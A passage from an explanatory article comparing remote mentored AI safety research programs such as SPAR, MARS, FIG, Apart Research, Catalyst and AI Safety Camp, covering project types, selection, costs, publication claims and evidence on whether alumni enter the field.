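Jérémy Andréoletti of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted one-page briefs on AI safety and security for French decision-makers. A brief succeeds if an official reads it and understands something important, which citation counts don't measure. Dan Greene of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund proposed building relationships with scientists, officials and civil society groups concerned about mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules of life, which immune systems might fail to recognize. The result of that project might be a list of contacts who now respond to Greene.

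Projects often aim to produce software. Martinet proposed a tracker of whether AI companies comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Katherine Stansifer of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wanted a prototype that finds virus-like sequences in samples of mixed genetic material, for use in a pandemic early warning system. Unlike papers, such tools need someone to maintain them after the mentees leave, because a tracker that nobody updates becomes misleading within a few months.

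Reviews of existing work suit people with little time or no technical training, such as the mentees who would compare DNA screening with controls on explosives. Choosing fair comparisons is difficult, since someone who picks only controls that failed will conclude that screening is likely to fail.

Mentees can also repeat earlier research under new conditions. Emilio Barkett of Columbia University proposed that they take a well-documented human behavior, adapt the experiment that established it, and test whether language models behave the same way. The original study provides the method, but mentees have to consider whether the model was trained on the original study and is repeating its result.

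Others analyze existing data. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had four editions of a survey of AI experts and wanted someone to look for patterns in them. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London proposed using British university applications from 2020 to 2025 to see whether students were turning away from subjects, such as law, that AI might automate. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the team could compare each subject's trend before and after. They would still have to rule out other reasons for a change, such as news about graduate salaries.

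Some mentees contribute to a larger product. Jakub Krys and Matthew Smith of the French nonprofit SaferAI offered three projects to extend their models of AI risks, two of them on cyberattacks. The mentees' work might become one improved estimate in a report with many authors, which could be more useful than a separate paper that few people read.

### Do most projects lead to papers?

SPAR says that most of its projects result in papers, and elsewhere on the same page that most lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as coauthors. The second claim is easier to meet, because researchers can post preprints without peer review. SPAR gives no count for any round and does not say how long after a round it checks.

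Kairos counted 80 projects in Fall 2025, so "most" would mean at least 41 papers from that round. More than 30 of the projects were about policy. If none of those led to a paper, more than four fifths of the others would need to have produced one. The claim is therefore probably true only if "papers" includes policy reports and working papers, or if the technical teams were remarkably successful.

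Even the number of projects is uncertain. SPAR advertised more than 90 for the Demo Day in December 2025, but some teams may have presented two pieces of work, or the organizers may have counted every project they had offered.

The claim is believable under the broader definition. SPAR (2025) required a final report, and a team whose mentor thinks the report is good enough can turn it into a preprint in a few more weeks. Mentors also have a reason to finish the preprint, because most researchers benefit from publications. But a preprint shows only that the team finished something and that its members were willing to put their names on it.

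Acceptance at a conference is stronger evidence, depending on whether the paper appears in the main program or at a workshop. The two conferences SPAR mentions, NeurIPS and ICML, are among the most important in machine learning. Several reviewers examine each submission to the main program, and the organizers accept roughly a quarter. Both conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings on particular subjects, which usually take shorter papers and unfinished work and accept a much larger share of submissions.

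SPAR says its research "has been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS" without specifying how many papers were accepted or whether they were in workshops or the main programs.

One version of the claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. On its website for the Demo Day of May 11, 2025, SPAR says that Spring 2025 projects had already been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS. That round began on February 10, after the January 30 deadline for ICML's main program, and NeurIPS was still taking submissions on Demo Day. A paper in ICML's main program would therefore have had to begin before the round, and one in NeurIPS's main program could only have been accepted after Demo Day. The organizers may have updated the website later in the year, or they may have meant workshops or projects that mentors had started earlier.

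SPAR also mentions coverage in TIME magazine. Journalists choose research that will interest their readers, so coverage is better evidence that a project reached the public than that its results were correct.

SPAR papers are hard to count from outside the program. Some teams may not mention SPAR, and a project's title can change completely between the proposal and the paper. The complementarity paper is easy to identify only because its acknowledgments name both SPAR and the round. A year after each round, SPAR could ask every mentor for a link to the project's output and sort the answers into main-conference papers, workshop papers, journal articles, preprints, other reports and no public output.

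A count after one year would still miss some papers. One team that started at the first AI Safety Camp in early 2018 published its paper in December 2020, and NeurIPS accepted it in 2021. A second count after three years would include most of these late papers. By then, one could also check which of them other researchers had used and whether anyone had maintained the software.

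## How do other remote mentored programs work?

People who don't get into SPAR, or whose interests don't fit its projects, can apply to several other programs that pair newcomers with experienced researchers online. These programs differ in where a project starts, who can apply and whose idea the team works on.

### MARS: a week together, then months apart

The program most like SPAR is MARS, which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in England runs about twice a year. MARS used to stand for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, but the hub has changed the last word to "Researchers", which also covers the working professionals it accepts. In its 2025 call, the hub described MARS as closest to SPAR in format and applicants. The main difference was that MARS teams begin with a week together in person.

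The fifth round, MARS V, began in July 2026. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, teams of two to four people were to spend a week together and then 8 to 10 weeks on remote research. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026) lists a workload of 8 to 15 or more hours a week, after two to four weeks of preparation. It also lists a sixth round for December 2026.

The in-person week makes up a large part of the work. Someone who works eight hours a week for ten weeks does 80 hours of remote research. If the first week in person adds another 40, it accounts for a third of the total. At 15 remote hours a week, it accounts for about a fifth.

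Those early hours are also when a team narrows its question, divides the work and runs into software problems. People in the same room can settle in ten minutes what might take a remote team two days of messages. Having met in person, they may also find it easier to admit later that they are stuck.

The hub says that mentors and participants have mostly liked the week and felt it gave projects momentum. That is believable, but forty hours of joint work at the start would probably give a project momentum even if people worked remotely. A program without a travel budget could ask teams to clear their calendars for a week and work together online. Teams would still make the early progress, though they would probably build less trust.

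Bringing people together also costs money. For the round that began in January 2025, the hub offered participants £100 and mentors £400 toward travel, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*. It designed that round mainly for people in Britain and asked everyone else to meet in British or European time zones. By 2026 it was inviting computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana and promising to fly participants to the United Kingdom, according to its *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers*. If flights, lodging and meals cost $1,500 a person, doing the same for 500 mentees would cost SPAR $750,000 a round.

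Participants pay nothing and work as volunteers. Mentors, at least in the 2025 summer round, could claim $30 an hour for about ten hours in the first week and for weekly meetings afterwards, or $600 in total with ten one-hour meetings. That is unlikely to persuade a senior researcher at an AI company, but a doctoral student might appreciate it. Each team also has a research manager, a role that Kairos was still trying to fill at SPAR in 2026.

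### How MARS matches people with projects

The hub finds mentors through an open call and referrals. Mentors bring their own projects, choose their own team and can withdraw if nobody suits them. SPAR works in much the same way, but the order is different. For the round that began in December 2025, mentors and participants both had to apply by October 1, according to the hub's *MARS 4.0 Mentor Application* and *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. Participants therefore filled in a general form before the hub had a final list of projects. Those who passed had a week to answer questions from particular mentors, which could take up to two hours per mentor, and some then had interviews or tests.

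Recruiting mentors and mentees at the same time shortens the round. The general form also saves applicants time, as central review does at MATS. Applying took yeedrag about four hours, compared with nine for SPAR, but the four hours were largely wasted because none of the projects appealed to yeedrag. The hub's rejection email also mistakenly let everyone turned down in that round see who the others were.

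MARS V had more than 20 projects with two to four people on each, which would be about 40 to 80 participants, or a few more. The hub does not seem to have published the number.

A notice from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) to mathematics students at Oxford describes five of the projects. (It lists Oxford as the location for the first week, although other notices list Cambridge.) In one project, Thomas Dooms of Goodfire and Ward Gauderis of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel planned to take a neural network apart using only its weights. Interpretability researchers more often feed a model many inputs and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, but they can miss a behavior that none of those inputs triggers. A method that needs no inputs would avoid this problem, but a large model has billions of weights, and it is hard to tell what any group of them does without running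 the model.

Shivam Raval of Harvard and Luiza Corpaci of the chipmaker AMD offered a project on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. A supervisor often has to decide whether two statements that look different mean the same thing, and people can disagree about that when the statements are in ordinary language. The project used algebraic laws because the proof checker Lean can verify how they are related, so the team would have an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The team would still have to find out whether a method that works on algebra also works on messier material.

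MARS gives each team at least $2,000 for computing, and technical teams also get a subscription to Anthropic's Claude. This is not always enough. In Manifund's *Compute funding for five mentored AI safety research projects*, a mentor asks for $83,332 for five projects, some of them from MARS, and says that other sources already cover the students' time and that the projects lack only computing. Without the 20 percent reserve, the request is roughly $14,000 per project, seven times the MARS minimum.

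### The Future Impact Group: philosophy and policy

The Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a part-time fellowship for people who want to work on AI policy or the philosophical side of AI safety. In *Our Vision for FIG*, Mehta and Dawes explain that most jobs on the world's most pressing problems are full-time, in person and in a handful of cities, and they believe that many capable researchers can't take them. Suryansh Mehta, who had moved into AI safety from research on global health grants, founded FIG in 2023. The group first supported work on subjects as different as global health and digital minds, and later narrowed its range.

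Philosophy is one of FIG's two main subjects. It suits part-time remote work better than most subjects do, because philosophers need no laboratory and hardly any computing, and can leave an argument for a few days and return to it. Other programs also have few places for philosophers. AI welfare, for example, was only a small category on SPAR's Spring 2026 list.

*Our Fellowship*, by the Future Impact Group (FIG), describes how a round worked in early 2025. Applicants chose from a list of projects, each with a project lead, FIG's equivalent of a SPAR mentor. FIG staff and the project lead both interviewed shortlisted applicants. Those selected became research associates for 12 weeks, working 5 to 10 hours a week, with group working sessions, help when they got stuck and career advice.

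Two interviews let FIG check that an applicant is reliable and the project lead check that they know the subject. This takes more staff time than SPAR's system, but makes it less likely that one busy researcher accepts someone after a quick look at a résumé.

In its 2024 call, the Future Impact Group named project leads from Google DeepMind, GovAI, METR and several smaller organizations, but did not explain how it had found them. It also said that participants had written confidential memos for meetings with American, European and Chinese companies that rent out computing power. Such a memo may influence a company more than a paper would, but it helps its writer less because they can't show it to their next employer.

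One recent FIG team worked with Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, on three projects about digital minds, meaning computer systems that might have experiences. The first was a set of ethical rules for research on such systems, based on the principles that already protect people and animals in experiments. The second was about how to tell one digital mind from another. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model, for example, it isn't obvious whether to count them as one potential mind or a thousand, and anyone measuring harm to them would need to know. The third was about what it would mean for an AI system to have a body. The team planned a public report on research ethics, with recommendations that institutions could adopt before anyone knows whether AI systems are conscious.

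FIG raised its minimum hours later in 2025. Effective Altruism's *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* lists at least eight hours a week, or 96 hours over 12 weeks, up from 60.

Applications for that round closed on October 19, 2025. FIG does not seem to have published dates for a 2026 round, though it has invited people to register their interest in future rounds.

It is also unclear whether FIG pays its associates. Its description of the fellowship doesn't mention money. yeedrag, who had not applied to FIG, lists it as paid and in person, but "in person" doesn't match FIG's own description, so "paid" may be wrong too. A text on the funding directory Granted AI describes MATS and FIG together as supporting fellows for 3 to 12 months with stipends. Perhaps FIG pays people on some projects or in longer placements. Anyone who needs the money may want to ask before applying.

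Policy researchers who already have a proposal may be better off at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which is running a part-time fellowship on advanced AI from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027. The fellowship is partly in person and comes with a $5,000 stipend. Fellows spend the five months talking to decision-makers and building coalitions to try to get a policy idea adopted, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. Most research programs leave this work out, so a mentee can finish an excellent report on chip exports without knowing whom to send it to.

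### Apart: a weekend contest instead of an application form

Most mentors choose people by their written applications, perhaps with an interview or a short test. Apart Research, a nonprofit that studies harmful manipulation by AI systems, first looks at people's work in weekend research contests called Sprints, which anyone can enter. Teams with promising projects can go on to the Apart Fellowship, where they have 12 to 24 weeks to develop the project into peer-reviewed research, with support from a research project manager.

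Apart's participants come up with their own research ideas, which SPAR does not require of beginners. Apart then drops most of the projects. It offers fellowships only after a team has a first result and Apart's staff have seen it, which is a much better basis for a decision than a paragraph about a planned experiment.

Between a weekend and the fellowship, Apart has used a stage called the Studio, which can show whether people will keep going once the work becomes dull. A weekend is too short to show this. Teams work on their proposals, book feedback sessions with Apart's staff over voice chat, and fill in a progress form that takes each person about five minutes a week. If a team stops filling in the form after two weeks, that is some evidence that it won't keep going. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* says that teams with the most suitable proposals may then be invited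 to the fellowship. Apart looks for people who are committed to good research, work well in a remote team and have enough time.

Apart Research's *About* lists more than 50 Sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects, and more than 100 researchers in the fellowship. That is roughly one fellow for every 87 participants. This ratio isn't an acceptance rate, because many participants presumably wanted only to take part in a weekend event, and Apart may count people once for each Sprint they enter.

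In an appeal for funding, Apart Research defends this narrowing as deliberate, saying it would rather concentrate its help on the strongest people and projects than carry everyone through. It adds that people who leave early still have research experience and something to show for it. This is an advantage over an ordinary application, since someone who spends eight hours on SPAR's forms and is rejected has no research to show for it. But the advantage applies only to people who submit a project. If the average team had three or four members, the 1,700 submissions came from about 5,100 to 6,800 participants, and between a fifth and two fifths of all participants submitted nothing.

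Contests also favor people who can give up a weekend and who work well in a hurry. This puts parents of small children and people with weekend jobs at a disadvantage, along with careful researchers who would spend the first two days reading. A weak participant can also do well because of strong teammates. Apart does not seem to have published any comparison of teams' results in a Sprint and in the fellowship. But a Sprint resembles research more than MATS's coding test did, so it would be surprising if it predicted as little.

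Another drawback is that a team with its own idea may not have a supervisor who knows the subject. A project manager can keep the work on schedule and notice a muddled argument, but can't be an expert on every idea that teams develop in a weekend.

Apart also runs fellowships with partners, and at least one works more like SPAR. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* describes a part-time fellowship, run with Atlas Computing, in which small teams work on mentors' projects. The teams study how to state exactly what a program should do and check that it does so, which becomes the hard part once AI systems can write the code easily. Few newcomers could find a good question in such a specialized field over a weekend, which may be why the mentors choose the questions.

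### Catalyst: a program only for undergraduates

The Catalyst Program ran its first round from September 28 to December 7, 2026. It accepts only undergraduates, who work online in small groups on a mentor's project. Projects can be about AI safety, global health and development, animal welfare or similar causes. Foerster, Hoffman and Habich (2026) say in *Catalyst Program mentor applications now open!* that they modeled the program on three existing ones, CHIRP, RIO and IRI, but wanted to reach students at any university.

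Students at Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge can apply to those three, and the organizers suggest that they do. Students elsewhere had no equivalent. In their call for students, the Catalyst Program organizers say they especially want people who have just finished an introductory course and are looking for a next step. At SPAR, such students now compete against doctoral students and professional engineers, whom Catalyst's rules exclude.

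The rule also changes who can mentor. Graduate students and professionals with experience in the cause area can propose projects, and so can highly experienced undergraduates, whom SPAR would accept only in exceptional circumstances. This wider pool makes mentors much easier to find. A fourth-year student who has done two research projects can teach a good deal to someone who has done none, but probably not how to judge whether the project matters.

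Foerster and colleagues suggest that mentors offer work from a backlog they have no time for, but admit that a program like theirs depends partly on the goodwill of senior people. An undergraduate with ten weeks and a full load of classes may well take more of a mentor's time than they save. The organizers keep this risk low by using a short application form and letting mentors pull out if no applicant is good enough.

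Groups meet their mentor at least once a week, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The organizers do not seem to have published the expected hours, the number of students or whether anyone is paid. Students had until September 14 to apply, two weeks before the start, so there was little time for long interviews or tests.

### Sentient Futures: bring a project or join one

A fifth program, the Sentient Futures Project Incubator, is remote and focuses on the welfare of future sentient beings, which could include animals and AI systems. The round from mid-February to late April 2026 had 39 mentors, and fellows could join a mentor's project or propose and develop their own.

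This helps people who have a good idea but know nobody who could supervise it. At SPAR, they would have to put the idea aside and work on somebody else's. Matching is harder, though, because a fellow's idea may not suit any of the 39 mentors well, whereas a mentor who writes a proposal has chosen a subject they know.

The program lasts eight weeks, so the organizers want either a finished piece of work, such as a report or policy memo, or a good intermediate one, such as a polished draft or prototype. Few people could complete a research paper in eight weeks of spare time, and a team that knows this from the start is less likely to rush out a weak one.

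EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* describes an even shorter online program, lasting five weeks, for people with little research experience, including self-taught programmers. It covers AI research in general rather than safety. Participants choose from a list of projects and receive credit for their part in work that may lead to a publication. Five weeks can be enough to contribute something useful to someone else's study, though it would be very short for a new one.

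### The five programs compared

"Unknown" means that the organizers do not appear to have published the information. The details for FIG combine its two rounds in 2025.

| | MARS | FIG fellowship | Apart Fellowship | Catalyst | Sentient Futures incubator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known round | July–October 2026; another planned for December | Winter 2025 | Still on offer in 2026; dates unknown | September 28–December 7, 2026 | February–April 2026 |
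| Source of the idea | Mentor | Project lead | Participants, through a Sprint | Mentor | Mentor or participant |
| How organizers find mentors | Open call and referrals | Unknown | Unknown; staff manage the projects | Open call | Unknown |
| Selection | General form, then mentors' questions, interviews or tests | Application, then interviews with FIG and the project lead | Sprint, further work on a proposal, then invitation | Application; later steps unknown | Application; later steps unknown |
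| Length | 1 week in person, then 8–10 weeks remote | 12 weeks | 12–24 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Hours a week | 8–15 or more | At least 8 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Size of latest round | More than 20 projects; participants unknown | Unknown | Unknown; more than 100 fellows in total | Unknown | 39 mentors; participants unknown |
| In-person part | First week, in England | Unknown; mainly remote | None known | None | None known |
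| Pay or fee for participants | Unpaid; no fee, and the hub covers travel, lodging and meals | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

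## How do mentored programs differ from AI Safety Camp?

When SPAR announced in 2023 that it would expand beyond Berkeley, a reader asked what the main difference was between SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and nobody seems to have answered. The question was reasonable because both programs run online for about three months, put newcomers into small teams, and let the person who proposed a project choose who works on it.

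A SPAR mentor supervises the team, while a project lead at AI Safety Camp belongs to the team and does a share of the work. How much this matters to a newcomer depends on the mentor or lead, and some people could do either job.

### From an idea to a team

The camp began in 2018 and now runs about once a year. Its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026, and according to Larkin, people can join teams for the next one from November 13 to 29, 2026.

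Prospective leads for AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition had to submit a proposal, finished or not, by September 28, 2025. In its proposal template, AI Safety Camp asks them to open the draft to comments so that the organizers can show it to trusted advisers. In its call for leads, it also promised everyone who applied on time at least one call with an organizer. The organizer whose ideas best matched the lead's would help improve the plan, with comments from previous leads. Applicants had until October 19 to respond, and the organizers judged only the revised version.

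The organizers asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, whether the lead had the skills and time to finish it, and what harm it might do. The most common danger is that safety research helps someone build more powerful AI, and the organizers reject a project if they expect it to advance AI capabilities more than safety. SPAR doesn't mention a test like this on its page for Spring 2026 mentors, although its reviewers may apply one.

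A project lead can build a project on an open problem they have read about, as long as they cite the source and understand why the problem matters.

AI Safety Camp accepted applications to join teams from November 1 to 23, a week later than the organizers first planned. According to its website, the camp offered 27 public projects, and applicants could choose among them or submit one general application for all of them. Leads had until December 21 to pick their teams. Work began on January 12, after an opening weekend, and ended on April 19, with final presentations planned for the following weekend.

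### SPAR and the camp, point by point

The table compares the eleventh camp with SPAR's Spring 2026 round, which has more figures available than Fall 2026. The camp and the Spring round overlapped, so a newcomer could have chosen between them.

| | SPAR, Spring 2026 | AI Safety Camp, eleventh edition |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's research experience | Usually the level of a late-stage doctoral student or MATS fellow | One year of a doctorate, a safety research program or internship, or something similar |
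| Leader's hours | 2–10 a week | At least 10 a week |
| Projects per leader | No fixed limit | One |
| Who vets proposals | SPAR's staff | The organizers, after helping to revise them |
| Who picks the team | The mentor | The project lead |
| Who decides about the work | The mentor, who can delegate | The lead, who can share decisions with the team |
| Typical team | About three mentees and a mentor | Perhaps five people, including the lead |
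| Length | 13 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Participants' hours | 5–20 a week | 10 a week |
| Projects offered | 137 | 27 public ones |
| Staff | Three at Kairos, who also ran other programs | Two organizers |
| Money for a project | Up to $30,000 | Up to $1,000 in the budget for the next edition |

The figure for the camp's teams is a guess based on one example. AI Safety Camp names five people in its 2025 results for a project to help the campaign group PauseAI grow, and the lead is normally listed first. Other teams are larger. A 2026 project on making safety tests easier for social scientists to run advertised eight places besides the lead's.

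If the 27 projects had five people each, about 135 people took part, which would be a little below the camp's record of 159, set in 2024, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. A team of five working the required ten hours a week does 700 hours in total, compared with 455 for a SPAR team with three mentees working ten hours a week and a mentor working five.

The camp's two organizers averaged 13 or 14 projects each, while Kairos's three staff members averaged more than 45. The camp's organizers could therefore go through a plan with its lead. SPAR had to rely much more on mentors to write a good plan themselves, which partly explains why it asks for more experience.

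The camp accepts a wider range of work in one respect, because some of its projects are political campaigns. Its organizers want future AI systems to be "either reasonably safe or not built at all". Its call for team members listed a project by Dr Waku to start a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI, with a goal of 1,000 subscribers. Another team would try to bring together artists, teachers, religious leaders and others who oppose harmful uses of AI.

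Leads of such projects must have overseen similar work before or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. For instance, someone who wants to help technology workers bargain collectively should have done that kind of organizing. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, a camp organizer asks for projects that respect other communities' concerns and have a well-defined aim that would help pause or stop AI.

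On a donation page, AI Safety Camp said it expected the number of projects on stopping or pausing AI to double to ten. Ten projects would be more than a third of the total at a camp the size of the one in 2026. SPAR has projects on how governments could verify limits on AI, but its mentors mostly offer research that would make such limits workable, so people who want to campaign for the limits will find more to do at the camp.

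The organizers ask only for a theory of change that is plausible under some reasonable assumptions, without trying to settle which view of AI is right. They tell applicants to decide for themselves which projects they believe in. This is fair to leads with unusual views, but it leaves a difficult judgment to applicants who may have just finished an introductory course.

The camp has far less money than SPAR. In the fundraising appeal *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen estimated that $40,000 would be enough to run that edition with 25 projects, not counting savings from earlier years. Another $30,000 would have paid for a third organizer and ten more projects. SPAR can give that much to a single project. The appeal sought $300,000, mostly for stipends, and raised $45,115.

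AI Safety Camp set the basic budget for its twelfth edition at $126,000, including salaries and project expenses. That is slightly less than the lowest salary Kairos advertised for one SPAR research manager.

### One project in both programs

Suppose a second-year doctoral student has a new interpretability method for finding the part of a language model that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The method compares the model's activations on pairs of requests that differ by one word. The student wants to know whether it works better than existing methods.

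At the camp, the student already has enough research experience to lead the project. The student's first plan covers five models and every kind of dangerous request. An organizer suggests narrowing it to two small models and to requests about weapons, and asks what result would show that the method had failed. The student can disagree, but the organizers will judge the revised plan and may reject it. If they accept it, the student recruits four people and settles the details with them. Two teammates run the new method, one runs the existing methods for comparison, and one writes the pairs of requests. The student checks the results and runs some of the experiments.

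One option for the student at SPAR is to apply as a mentor under its rule for junior graduate students, if their own research is already in interpretability. They would write the plan without the detailed help that AI Safety Camp gives, but once SPAR accepted it, they would have as much control over its scope as a lead at the camp.

If the student's thesis is on computer networks, SPAR will probably turn down the proposal. The student can still apply to be a mentee, but would have to join an interpretability project that somebody else has planned. They could offer to test the new method as an addition to that project, and the mentor might agree if it didn't delay the main work.

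In the fourth week, the new method finds what looks like a refusal mechanism in a model with random weights, which has never learned to refuse anything. The code may have a bug, or the method may be picking up differences between the requests themselves. At the mentee's next weekly meeting, an experienced interpretability mentor would probably recognize the problem and suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart.

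A doctoral student who gets stuck while leading an AI Safety Camp project has to work out the answer. A teammate may know it. The student's supervisor or someone who commented on the plan may know it too, but neither has promised to help during the project. If the whole team of five spends two weeks on the problem, it loses 100 hours. If the student is a SPAR mentor instead, the mentees are in much the same position, because the person who is supposed to answer their question doesn't know either.

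Suppose that in the seventh week the student has to finish a thesis chapter and can't work on the project for three weeks. The camp's team can probably carry on for a while, since four other people know the plan and meet every week. In 2024, AI Safety Camp gave each team a coordinator, who scheduled meetings and checked on everyone's progress but otherwise worked like any other member. In its call for leads that year, the camp allowed the lead to take this role too, but then the team would have no coordinator if the lead were away. Next, the team would write to the organizers, who know the plan and could help cut it down.

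If the student is a SPAR mentor, the mentees can also continue, but they may be less used to making decisions without the mentor. SPAR's staff should notice the stalled project from the team's written reports, even if nobody complains. They could then press the mentor to return or help the mentees narrow the question. The research managers Kairos plans to hire would make this easier. If it hired two for 137 projects, each would have nearly 70, about five times as many as each of the camp's organizers had in 2026, though the managers wouldn't also have to raise money and run the rest of the program.

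The student's budget would also depend on the program. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, the $1,000 in the camp's latest budget would pay for 500 hours, which should be enough for two small models. A SPAR grant of $30,000 would pay for 15,000 hours, so the student could try the method on a much larger model.

### Who gains from which arrangement?

Supervision is most useful to people who can't yet tell when they are going wrong. They may write good code that answers the wrong question, or stop checking a result because it is the one they wanted. A good mentor catches such mistakes early and explains them, so the mentee is less likely to repeat them.

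A mentor can also give a reference. If a mentor has supervised ten people, an employer can learn something from hearing that one mentee was the best of them. A camp lead who is only a year ahead of the teammates can't make that comparison, but after working beside them for ten hours a week, the lead may know their habits better than a mentor who saw them for an hour. Nobody on the project is senior to the lead, so a lead who needs a reference would have to ask an organizer or rely on the finished work.

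AI Safety Camp's great advantage for someone with an idea is that they can recruit a team without first finding a senior researcher willing to supervise the project. The camp says it reaches people from fields such as law and hardware design, and from places such as India, who may not know any established AI safety researchers. Project leads also get more practice than mentees at choosing a question, persuading strangers to work on it and keeping them going when the first results are poor.

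Only the lead gets the full benefit, though. In a camp with 27 teams of five, a fifth of the participants work on a project they proposed. The other four fifths joined someone else's project, as they would have at SPAR, and they may have a less experienced leader. A few leads share more of the control. One planned to find ways for consumers to put pressure on AI companies and said that the participants would negotiate the actual plan among themselves. That lead was less flexible about who could take part, and excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." because the project was meant to reflect the values of most people. (Rationalists here are members of an online community, centered on LessWrong, that has had a large influence on AI safety.)

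Besides training people, the camp gives neglected ideas a chance. SPAR's mentors write the proposals, so if established researchers all overlook the same problem, mentees will rarely work on it. In the camp's 2026 edition, the research group Groundless Alignment had three tracks. In one, participants would design ways to use AI while it is very cheap and fast but still only moderately intelligent. In another, they would explore the claim that AI will keep struggling to have integrity. Many safety researchers start from the very different expectation that AI systems will soon be far more capable than people.

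However, most neglected ideas are neglected for good reasons, and beginners will struggle to judge which ones deserve 700 hours of a team's time. The camp's organizers seem to agree that this is a weakness, and they plan to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously from the twelfth edition on. That should exclude some bad projects, but it could also make the camp less open to unusual ones, depending on how the organizers treat assumptions they don't share.

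AI Safety Camp had been asking leads for their theories of change. During a discussion about fundraising, someone pointed out that the camp had not made its own clear enough, and a former organizer then wrote *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*.

A beginner without an idea of their own will usually do better with an experienced SPAR mentor, if one accepts them. Someone with a promising idea and a year or two of research experience has more to gain from leading a team at the camp. The choice between a junior SPAR mentor and an equally junior camp lead is less clear for a beginner, because the programs are then very similar.

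### How sharp is the difference?

SPAR and AI Safety Camp draw on some of the same people. Joel Christoph apparently planned a project for each in early 2026. If both went ahead, Christoph led a camp team and mentored a SPAR team at the same time for nine weeks. Since the same person would have been guiding both, it would be odd to call the SPAR team expertly supervised and the camp team a group of peers.

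Many of the graduate students and MATS fellows SPAR wanted as mentors when it started in 2023 would qualify as leads at AI Safety Camp today.

AI Safety Camp also welcomes senior researchers as leads if they want a remote team to work on their questions. Its other participants aren't always beginners. Erik Leklem, who donated to the twelfth edition, was moving into AI safety from a US government career in national security and AI governance. He had joined a project on designing mass movements for safe AI, led by Ananthi Al Ramiah, who has a doctorate.

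SPAR mentees can also have substantial ownership of their projects, like those in line for first authorship on the crisis bargaining project. A mentor who spends ten hours a week on one project and writes code with the mentees is hard to tell apart from an AI Safety Camp lead.

AI Safety Camp requires its leads to run only one project and spend at least ten hours a week on it, whereas a SPAR mentor may run several and spend two hours a week on each. Some of a camp lead's hours go to their own part of the research, but they are working on the same problem as the rest of the team. SPAR's higher bar for mentors makes it more likely that the leader knows the subject well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be available when a mentee gets stuck.

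Before accepting a place, an applicant can look up the leader's publications and ask how many hours a week the leader will work on the project, whether the leader has used the planned methods before, and who would take over if the leader had to stop. A professor who has only two hours a week might be the better choice for someone who programs well and mainly needs help judging results. Someone who needs help with code every few days would be better off with a second-year student who works on the project every evening.

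## Do participants go on to work in AI safety because of these programs?

Some former mentees now work in AI safety, but this doesn't show that a program is the reason they do, or that the field has researchers it would otherwise lack.

Suppose 100 mentees finish a round and 30 of them work in AI safety two years later. If 20 of the 30 would have done so without the program, it brought in the other 10. If seven of those 10 took jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good candidates, and those candidates then gave up on AI safety, the program added only three researchers to the field. Organizers can find the 30 by searching online, but they need to know what similar people do without the program to estimate the 10, and they have to ask employers to estimate the three.

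The number of participants who go on to work in AI safety can be much larger than the number who do so because of the program. An online course on AI alignment admitted 342 people in 2022, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, the organizers counted 123 who were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. The organizers thought that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course, and that the course had helped the 85 find good roles sooner.

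Most SPAR applicants probably resemble the 85, since few people would volunteer for three months of unpaid research in a field they had not considered joining. SPAR may therefore affect how soon people start working in AI safety, and how good they are when they start, more than whether they work in it at all.

### What the programs publish

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety checked what 17 talent programs had published about their results. The list included SPAR, MARS, MATS, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research. Kairos, which runs SPAR, accounted for four of the 17 entries because the list also included two of its other programs and Kairos as a whole.

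None of the 17 had published data on a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, similar people who never applied, or applicants who lost a lottery. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures. One gave the full cost of each outcome, and none had decided before a round began which outcomes to count.

Response rates matter because successful alumni may be more willing to answer surveys. If only 30 percent of alumni respond and 90 percent of those work in AI safety, the true share of all alumni could be anywhere from 27 to 97 percent.

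MATS has published more about its alumni's careers than most programs have. In one survey, which 46 percent of alumni answered, 54 percent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Most of the 123 alumni who responded to a later survey, in 2025, worked in AI safety. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

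MATS also reports that 30 percent of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, the figure that most struck the auditor. People that motivated might well have entered the field on their own, so MATS's results may partly reflect whom it selects. By the same reasoning SPAR looks worse, because all its mentees work unpaid, but the comparison may not mean much, since giving up a few evenings a week shows much less determination than giving up a salary for three months.

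### How program staff replied

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the fellowship mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to reach people who would otherwise never have entered the field. Kidd cited an earlier survey in which 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent by one to six months.

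Getting people into AI safety sooner is a sensible aim, and organizers can test whether they achieve it by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to get their first job in the field, rather than whether they get one at all. The auditor pointed out that this time is easy to measure.

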